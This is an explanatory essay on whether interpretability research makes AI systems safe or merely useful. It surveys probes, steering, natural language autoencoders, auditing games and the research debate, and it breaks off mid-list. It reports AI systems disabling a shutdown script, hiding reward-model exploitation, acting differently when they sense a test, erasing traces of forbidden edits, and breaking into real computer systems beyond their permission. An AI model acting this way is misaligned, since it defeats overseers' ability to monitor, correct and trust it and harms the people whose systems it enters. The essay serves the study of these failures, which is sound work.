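# Does understanding AI systems make them safe, or only useful?

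## What is meant by understanding, useful and secure?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and why the model produces the outputs it does. Many interpretability researchers hope their work will make AI safe by letting engineers see how a model arrives at an answer and catch a bad process before it does damage. Critics mostly accept that the research produces knowledge. Engineers can use that knowledge to build better products, but critics think it gives little protection once somebody, or the AI itself, is looking for a way around the safeguards. Some critics add that the research may bring powerful AI sooner than anyone is ready for it.

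Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) ask in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They answer cautiously that many earlier studies assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They also ask whether other methods would do safety jobs, such as detecting deception, just as well. They recommend treating interpretability as one layer in a defence in depth, a stack of imperfect safeguards in which one catches what another misses.

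Some of the disagreement arises because people use "understanding" for at least two quite different kinds of knowledge, and often say "safe" when they mean "works well".

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into making one. There is an architecture, which fixes how the weights (θ, taken together) combine with an input x to give an output f(x; θ). There is a dataset, and an objective or loss L(θ), which measures how badly the network does on that data. And there is a learning rule, which in its simplest form repeats one step many times over:

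θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights, which start out random, slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the errors. A language model is trained on text, and its basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. After enough steps, the network can translate, write code and answer questions about law.

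Developers choose all of those ingredients, but nobody writes the procedure for translating. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms a network learns, and almost never do. One example is a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve. The network learned a method built from Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

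Anyone with access to a network can record every weight and every activation (a number the network computes while processing an input). Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. Even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons too.

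### The tools

Researchers can begin with a concept and look for it inside the model, or take the model apart and ask what the pieces do.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, chosen in advance, from a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, label them, and train a classifier, which can be as simple as logistic regression, to tell them apart. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

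A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no list of concepts. It approximates each set of activations h(x) as a weighted sum of directions, h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, from a dictionary that can have millions of entries. Nearly all the weights α are zero for any one input. People or other language models then try to label each direction, or feature, from the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a plausible label but play no part in what the model does next.

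A circuit describes the steps by which a model produces a behaviour, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. It consists of a subset of the model's components and the connections between them. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by checking whether it reproduces the model's performance on a set of examples. This test does not show what the model does on unusual inputs or through backup routes outside the circuit. Circuits are the clearest example of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that tries to identify the internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour.

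Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined medical chatbot that drops sound advice as soon as the patient objects. Engineers write k pairs of sentences, in which h⁺ are the model's activations on the sentence that stands firm and h⁻ those on the sentence that caves in, and average the differences:

v = (1/k) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

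Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes makes it more likely to stick to its position. A direction that works on one dataset often works less well on related tasks.

The newest tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic train two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is scored on how close the rebuilt version is to the original. This score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the description's accuracy, because nobody can directly check what an activation means. Anthropic warns in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes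 refer to phrases that were never in the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on auditing, the work of investigating a model for hidden problems. Results on every test improved early in training, but training further to raise the score could make some of them worse.

### Two things people call understanding

Having these tools falls short of understanding a network. Sharkey and colleagues propose that people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as tighter control or a better network design. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is very hard, and anyone who could do it would be most of the way to finding hidden failures. Improving a design is much easier, so a research programme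 could succeed by this definition just by leading to better products, which is roughly what the critics think is happening.

The definition is also about one trained network. People who speak of understanding AI may instead mean the theory of deep learning, which is general knowledge of why a training method, an architecture or an amount of data gives the results it does.

The case for separating two kinds of understanding goes back to Steven Byrnes's comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). In that post, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up the ideas of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) Byrnes argued that knowing what a particular model's weights and activations are doing is great for safety. He thought that knowing why an architecture,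 a learning algorithm and its settings work well does a lot for capabilities (what a model can do, whatever people use it for) but not much for safety. He expected design knowledge to advance by default, because researchers who have it will outcompete those who search blindly, but thought the study of individual models might not happen unless people worked to make it a priority.

Byrnes's division is perhaps too neat, and is best read as a hypothesis about whether each kind of understanding mainly benefits safety or capabilities. Olah replied that many people expect insight into trained models to drive better designs. Theorists also do not accept that their subject is only good for capabilities. Simon and colleagues grant that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error, and much of what they want from theory is practical, such as better performance from the same data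 and computing power, with less tuning. But they also argue on safety grounds that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate, and that a theory of training could support mechanistic interpretability, much as physics supports biology.

The theory that Simon and colleagues foresee favours accurate predictions about the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That is a sensible choice for explaining why training works, but it leaves a gap for security, where the worst case matters.

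### Useful, secure, safe

An AI system is useful if it works well on the inputs that normally occur. It is secure if it keeps working when someone or something searches for inputs or behaviours that make it fail.

A front-door lock can be useful without being secure. Suppose a lock has never jammed and its key turns smoothly in all weather, but a burglar can open it with a hairpin in ten seconds. Asking the residents how well the lock works won't reveal this, because none of them tries a hairpin. A locksmith who learns exactly why some locks jam can build a smoother one, but that won't do much to stop the burglar.

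The difference between useful and secure can also be expressed mathematically. Let fail(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise. Usefulness depends on the average of fail(x) over ordinary inputs. Security depends on something closer to the maximum of fail(x) over every input an opponent could choose, so a failure too rare to affect the average can still make the system insecure. Real opponents have limited time and skill, so security comes in degrees, and a system can withstand a weak search for failures but not a strong one.

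Current AI falls short on both counts. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) notes that AI systems can misbehave badly even without an adversary, and that attackers can construct inputs that produce the results they want.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Pace, 2019) is the source of the distinction between usefulness and security, and it gives a reason specific to AI. In most engineering the opponents are other people, but AI research aims to build optimisers more powerful than any that exist, so a system that is not quite what its builders wanted may itself search for gaps. "Adversarial optimisation" therefore means any search, by a person, a training process or a model, that selects for cases where a safeguard or measure fails. This does not require malice, since a training process has no intentions but still favours whatever scores well.

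"Safe" is the broadest of these terms. A safe system does not cause serious harm to its users or anyone else, even when it works as built. An unpickable lock on a fire exit that opens only with a key reliably keeps burglars out, but it can trap people in a fire. Similarly, an AI model can reliably pursue, under any pressure, a goal that nobody should have given it. Interpretability does not supply the right goal. Barez and colleagues observe that engineers who understand how a model refuses dangerous requests can audit and adjust the refusals, but cannot learn from this what the model should value. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is a separate task, and even an aligned system is not safe if its users intend harm.

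Conversely, a system can be safe without being very secure, as long as nothing searches hard for its weaknesses or it is too weak to do much damage. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah relied on this in his reply to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He agreed that security is necessary when there are powerful adversarial optimisers, but thought the better plan was not to build any.

### Three claims

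Shah also wrote a short summary of Pace's post, and the whole dispute is in it. It comes apart into three claims:

1. Understanding AI makes it more useful.
2. Understanding AI does not make it secure.
3. The speed-up that understanding causes is, on balance, bad for alignment. (Defenders of the research hold that it is good.)

Whether understanding AI systems makes them more useful is largely a question of historical record, since people either built better systems because they understood something or got there by trial and error. Shah believed that it does for a general reason, arguing that people who put things together at random get things that do not work or that have unintended side effects. He treats being useful and doing what the builder wants as a single achievement. Pace objects that, under pressure, a system can do one without the other.

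The security claim has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form is that understanding never makes a system more secure, and a single good counterexample would refute it. Pace defends the weak form, that a gain in transparency can make a system more useful without making it more secure, because kinds of misbehaviour that the tools cannot detect continue as before. A single counterexample does not count against the weak form, but a pattern of better-understood systems holding up better under attack would.

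The acceleration claim is the hardest to test, since it compares the actual world with one in which the research never happened. Raymond Arnold, whose exchange with Shah prompted Pace's post, worried about a middle stage in which people understand enough to build powerful AI but too little to make it safe. Shah thought better understanding was worthwhile even if it brought powerful AI sooner. According to Hubinger, Olah argued separately that the acceleration was not a major concern.

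People can combine these positions in almost any way. A sceptic who thinks interpretability has achieved very little will reject the usefulness claim and accept the security claim. Somebody else may accept both and still welcome the speed-up, if the faster route leads to designs that are easier to align. A third person may think that understanding does make systems more secure, but that the time lost is worth more than the security gained. Whether the speed-up is good or bad is only a question if understanding does speed something up.

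## How could understanding a model make it safer?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that many of the dangers of AI arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. In his view, developers who do not understand a model's workings cannot predict how it might misbehave, so they struggle to rule out any kind of misbehaviour. They find jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by trial and error. Deception is especially hard to test for, because a deceptive model's behaviour is not trustworthy evidence. Amodei likens testing for it from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

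Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models, with a high chance of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems found, and scan it again. He was ready to "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but he feared that this might be too late, since AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had a nearer goal, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also wanted the US to restrict exports of AI chips to China, so that democracies could use part of their lead to give interpretability time to catch up.

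He acknowledges that understanding a model does not by itself make it safe. Even if researchers had found every concept and circuit in a model, he writes, someone would still have to work out what to do with them.

### Five routes

Most proposals use understanding for one of five jobs, which differ a lot in how much of the model one has to understand. Each job also has a competing black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning.

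To find a problem in a model before release, an auditor needs only a good lead, such as a suspicious feature, which ordinary testing can then confirm. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Clearing a model is much harder, because the auditor must show that it won't fail on any input it could meet, whereas a single failing input is enough to establish a problem. One plan for clearing a model, called enumerative safety, is to list all its features and check for dangerous ones. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

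The alternative to understanding a model is behavioural testing, in which auditors put the model through many scenarios and try to provoke misbehaviour. This needs no theory of how the model works, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 until researchers suppressed its internal awareness of being tested, after which it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

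Monitoring a model in use requires less understanding, because engineers need only one signal in the activations that goes with the behaviour they are worried about. Arguably they need no understanding at all, and *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* classes a probe used only as a classifier as making no use of human understanding. Gaps in the engineers' knowledge mean that the monitor misses some cases, which is tolerable if there are other safeguards. The alternative is to read the model's outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which is easy but only catches what the model writes down.

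To find the cause of a bad behaviour, investigators also need to understand only the case in front of them. They have to identify which internal steps or details of the situation produced the behaviour, then change those and see whether it goes away. Sometimes reading the chain of thought and rewording the prompt is enough. While working through a set of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Nanda and colleagues inferred from its written reasoning that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it complied every time, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

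Predicting what a model will do in a new situation is much harder. Even if researchers understood perfectly how a model handles customer complaints, they would know little about how it would run a company, because parts of the network that were inactive before may become active and override the parts they studied. They would need to understand nearly all of the model or have a general theory of how training shapes behaviour. The black-box alternative is to test the model in conditions as close as possible to the new ones and extrapolate, without knowing whether the test conditions are close enough.

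Repairing or shaping a model takes an intermediate level of understanding. Engineers can change a behaviour with one intervention that works, such as a steering direction, but to do so safely they must also know what else it affects. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Such interventions compete with prompting and further training. A bolder proposal, retargeting, is to find where a model represents its goal and swap in a better one. That requires thorough knowledge of how the model represents and uses goals, though perhaps of little else.

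### The case that other methods would do better

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) doubted nearly all of these routes. He went through twenty proposed benefits listed by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and rejected most of them. His general objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

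Charbel-Raphaël thought that auditing for deception was out of reach. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, only the top two of which offer any way to deal with deception, and Charbel-Raphaël put the field at level two. He also quoted Hubinger on a problem that better tools would not obviously solve. A factory cleaning robot has no plans for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had the chance to seize power may contain no plan to do so, so an auditor would find nothing, even though the model might still take the chance when it came.

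He thinks listing a model's features does not help much either, because a single feature is not dangerous on its own. A feature for guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. The danger comes from how features combine and how the model interacts with the world around it. For example, a model could follow instructions from a book, and nobody would find those instructions in its weights.

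On prediction, Nanda had cited induction heads, components that let a model continue a repeated sequence, as a case where interpretability showed that models can gain abilities abruptly. Charbel-Raphaël replied that anyone could see the jump by testing whether the model could copy random sequences, and that interpretability only linked it to a component afterwards. He was also unimpressed by reverse engineering. The analysis of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small explains why the model favors "Mary" over "John" in a sentence, but not why those two names were the candidates.

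He also worried that the research creates a false sense of control. Sharkey and colleagues report one such case, in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation in 2023 by falsely claiming that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. He added that even fully understanding models would leave other dangers, since people fully understand how atomic bombs work and the bombs are still dangerous. He would rather have seen more work on governance, coordination, and keeping models' reasoning in plain English.

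Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up uses that are very hard to foresee. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Charbel-Raphaël had called for AI that is safe by design, and Ngo answered that the way to get it is to understand what goes on inside the networks. Potts similarly argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that deep causal theories have always led to new techniques in science and engineering.

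Ngo is probably right that a list of foreseeable uses understates the value of basic research. But his argument would support almost any serious study of neural networks, so it doesn't show how many people should work on interpretability. It also gives little reason to expect that the unforeseen uses will favour safety over capabilities. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on it.

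Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, defended the work more concretely, as a bet on giving alignment researchers new abilities. If a model misbehaves alarmingly, for instance, they might be able to tell whether it was deceiving people, exploiting a loophole or simply missing a fact. He also pointed out that some objections, such as that the work could also help make models more capable, apply to any technique for building aligned models.

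In comments on Charbel-Raphaël's post, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that mechanistic interpretability, if it means building up an explanation from small components, probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. He thought researchers should be able to pick a part of the model at random and almost always account for 90% of what training put into it. Roughly, that means they could use their explanations to build an AI as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated that the explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Work on curve-detecting neurons in image models had explained about half of the loss, but he estimated that this was well under 10% on his measure. He thought top-down methods, which look for high-level properties directly, could be useful without an explanation anywhere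 near this complete.

Around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël went back over his post and graded it.

| Claim made in 2023 | His later confidence that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems | over 90% |
| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | over 90% |
| Serious risks remain even if interpretability succeeds completely | over 90% |
| It gives a false sense of control | 70–90% |
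| Labelled features would not tell us what is dangerous | 70–90% |
| Other methods usually do the job better | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Listing all the features is not feasible | 30–70% |
| Steering is just a new form of prompting or fine-tuning | 30–70% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for public interpretability research | under 10% |

He was assessing his own work, before the results of 2025 and 2026. He still thought other methods were usually better, and could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the classical ones at a practical task on a realistic model. But his views varied with how much knowledge each route requires. He was surest about prediction and reverse engineering, which need near-complete knowledge. He had moved furthest towards interpretability on steering and probes, which need less, and he had been surprised when a simple probe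 caught deliberately planted bad behaviour.

### Complete understanding, or whatever works?

Nanda, whose list Charbel-Raphaël had attacked, later moved some way towards his position. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In the approach the team calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models, and try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones.

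Their experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and made their reconstructions of activations more accurate, but didn't know how much that improvement mattered. It learned far more by testing a specific prediction, that probes built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. Others had trouble too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that different teams using sparse autoencoders to map the same AI reported different results.

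A proxy task can also mislead, as the team admits. A lie detector might score very well on a benchmark by detecting models that openly tell themselves to lie, but miss any strategic deception.

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the older aim of full understanding a few days later. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by making it print messages as it runs, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding would be like opening a debugger and seeing at once which assumptions were wrong. He also expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, and if developers do not know why a fix works, they cannot tell when it will stop working.

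Gao argues that this programme can also measure its progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far. Still, a well-known circuit from 2022 involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the team trained its models to be easy to interpret.

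One commenter on Gao's post thought the goal was unattainable, because answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure in it would overturn the answer, and nobody can hold that much detail in mind. If Gao would accept answers that were more robust but not certain, the commenter saw little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one.

News from October 2026 supports the ambitious side, though less than some excited reactions implied. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. He puts a newer model, Qwen3-32B, at roughly 90% on a related measure, but Zvi warns in *I Can See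 Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Nanda objects that labeling neurons does not fully explain what a model is doing, since a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

That objection hardly affects monitoring, investigating a known failure or finding leads in an audit, which can all work with partial knowledge. Repair can too, as long as engineers test for side effects. The objection matters a great deal for ruling out hidden problems in a model and for predicting what it will do far from anything tested. Both require nearly complete knowledge, which only the ambitious programme aims for.

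*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes combining basic and applied research, and draws on Donald Stokes's writing about the balance between them. Researchers would choose practical problems but try to understand them deeply enough to know where a solution should work and where it should not. For a deception probe, this might mean finding out why it misses certain lies before anyone relies on it.

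Anthropic has reached a similar position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has turned to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that Claude and other models have now attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed up Goodfire for a related purpose in November 2026. Goodfire, one of four outside assessors, is to analyse model internals and help monitor and debug training runs.

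Lindsey's other main reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens what had been a strong part of Charbel-Raphaël's case. He expected models to keep reasoning in readable English, which was the main alternative that interpretability had to improve on for monitoring and tracing causes.

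## What has interpretability done for safety so far?

Anthropic now uses interpretability tools to audit new models before release and to investigate cases where Claude did something it should not have. This is a real change since the start of 2025, when Charbel-Raphaël still knew of no practical task where mechanistic techniques did best. But Anthropic's use of these tools doesn't show that it needs them. To show that looking inside a model made anyone safer, researchers have to compare it with what a person could learn by prompting the model and reading what it writes. Many studies leave out that comparison, and in several that include it, looking inside the model has little or no advantage.

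### Putting activations into words

The tool behind many of the recent results is the natural language autoencoder, the pair of model copies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activations h from one word in one layer inserted where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. It writes a description z, usually four or five short snippets. The other copy, the reconstructor, turns z into a guess R(z) at the original numbers, and training reduces the average squared error:

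loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, so training makes a description more likely if the reconstructor reconstructs the activation accurately from it. The team measures the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Its tools reach 0.6 to 0.8.

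This loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

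Many of the descriptions are still wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such false claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. But the researchers could only check claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors mostly care about claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked against a text.

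One way around this problem is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. "Rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

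They also tried a case closer to safety. A user asked for an odd number, but a system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it became much more likely to give an odd number. This is better evidence than the rhyme example, because the edit did not contain the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

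The most practical success involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model used it. In one conversation, they mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only plausible clue to that language. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An engineer with only the transcripts might have had the same idea, since replies in the wrong language also suggest a problem with the training data, but nobody tested this.

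### Knowing that it is a test

Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to check whether it has identified a possible safety test, but a model can represent that possibility internally without writing it down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write it down. They used sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random positions in each response, generated a description at each, and counted the response as test-aware if a grading model found a clear reference to testing in any of the descriptions. They used 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude on code as a control. The method flagged two of these (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of the sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those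 ten, the written reasoning never mentioned a test.

In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair, but it did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its reasoning showed no sign of suspicion, but a description at one position read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use, rose when they steered the model towards test awareness, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

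So the tool seems to pick up something real that the written reasoning leaves out, but the percentage it gives isn't reliable. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness than the model had stated in writing. A sample of fifty random positions out of several thousand often missed the relevant passage, and the tool found nothing even at positions right next to that passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a probe might also work, as might asking the model afterwards whether this was a test. They prefer their tool to a follow-up question partly because a deceptive model could lie in its answer.

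Steering can also help test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety evaluation. Researchers derive a steering direction for test awareness from matched prompts that do and do not say the model is being tested, then subtract it during the evaluation. In earlier work, Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8%. The clean result before steering had therefore depended, at least partly, on the model recognising the test.

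A steered model differs somewhat from the one people use, so the 8% doesn't predict how Sonnet 4.5 behaves with its users. Pushing activations in any direction can disturb a network, so researchers need to try random directions of the same size to check that the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. With Opus 4.6, they kept the push to about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, which generally left its writing coherent. Researchers can instead write more realistic tests, a black-box method that avoids tampering with the model. But they have to redo this work for every evaluation, and a sufficiently capable model may still notice that it is being tested.

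Test-awareness steering is probably the best thing interpretability has done for safety so far. It showed a developer that a reassuring result was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, which ordinary testing had not shown. It also required very little understanding, since steering along one direction in the model's activations was enough and nobody had to know how the model came to classify a situation as a test.

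### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret flaw and a second group, the auditors, tries to find it. The first group can then check the auditors' answers, which is impossible with a model whose flaws nobody knows.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose trainers had fed it documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause, which was that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

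Agents that could talk to the model and use the autoencoder found the cause without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found this described as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that had the full training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help in either setting. They turned up features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

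The success had limits. When the agents could search only the set of documents containing the fake study, plain text search did well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The team had also changed the marking scheme, because the older one gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the new tool.

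The choice of layer is a bigger concern than the marking. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the overall concept. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to read.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on a much larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An auditing agent investigated the models with 13 sets of tools. Anthropic reports that the most effective tools overall were black-box ones that use a second model to generate varied prompts for the target. Tools that read the target's internals could help, but mainly when the hidden behaviour was easier to find.

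The agent often limited the audits. Some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but did not improve the audits, because the agent used them too little, could not separate the signal from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. The amount of output may partly explain this. *AuditBench* ran one tool, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), on 50 fixed prompts and collected five descriptions for every word. An auditor then had to find the one that mattered. *AuditBench* came out three months before natural language autoencoders, so its results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than against reading internals in general.

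Another reason to be careful with auditing games, as Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues point out, is that many do not check whether simply asking the model would have revealed the secret. An agent that succeeds with an interpretability tool may have succeeded because it asked good questions. Their benchmark, Pando, is designed to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the questions. It has 720 models that follow hidden decision rules. When asked, some explain their rule truthfully, some give no explanation, and some confidently describe a different rule. An auditing agent sees ten examples of a model's decisions and must predict new ones, with or without an interpretability tool. A tool that detects something real in the model should improve the agent's predictions when the model gives no explanation or a false one.

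Bazzani and Mossing have since built tests closer to an auditor's work, such as detecting that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. They also extended the autoencoder to read several layers and positions at once, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims. Long transcripts had been a serious problem because the original tool generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, which makes reading every position impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. In most audits, people still have to guess which parts of a transcript to examine.

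### Explaining what went wrong in real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic researchers also studied misbehaviour that had not been planted. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gave itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Researchers found that internal representations of "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active at that moment, and a verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The transcript already showed the forbidden action, but the internal findings added evidence about the model's intention, which matters when a developer has to decide whether a model is clumsy or deceptive.

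These tools faced a harder test when Anthropic investigated four much more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation.

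Anthropic at first took this reasoning more or less at face value, and in July 2026 called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later changed its mind. Most of the evidence that changed it came from black-box experiments:

- Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps.
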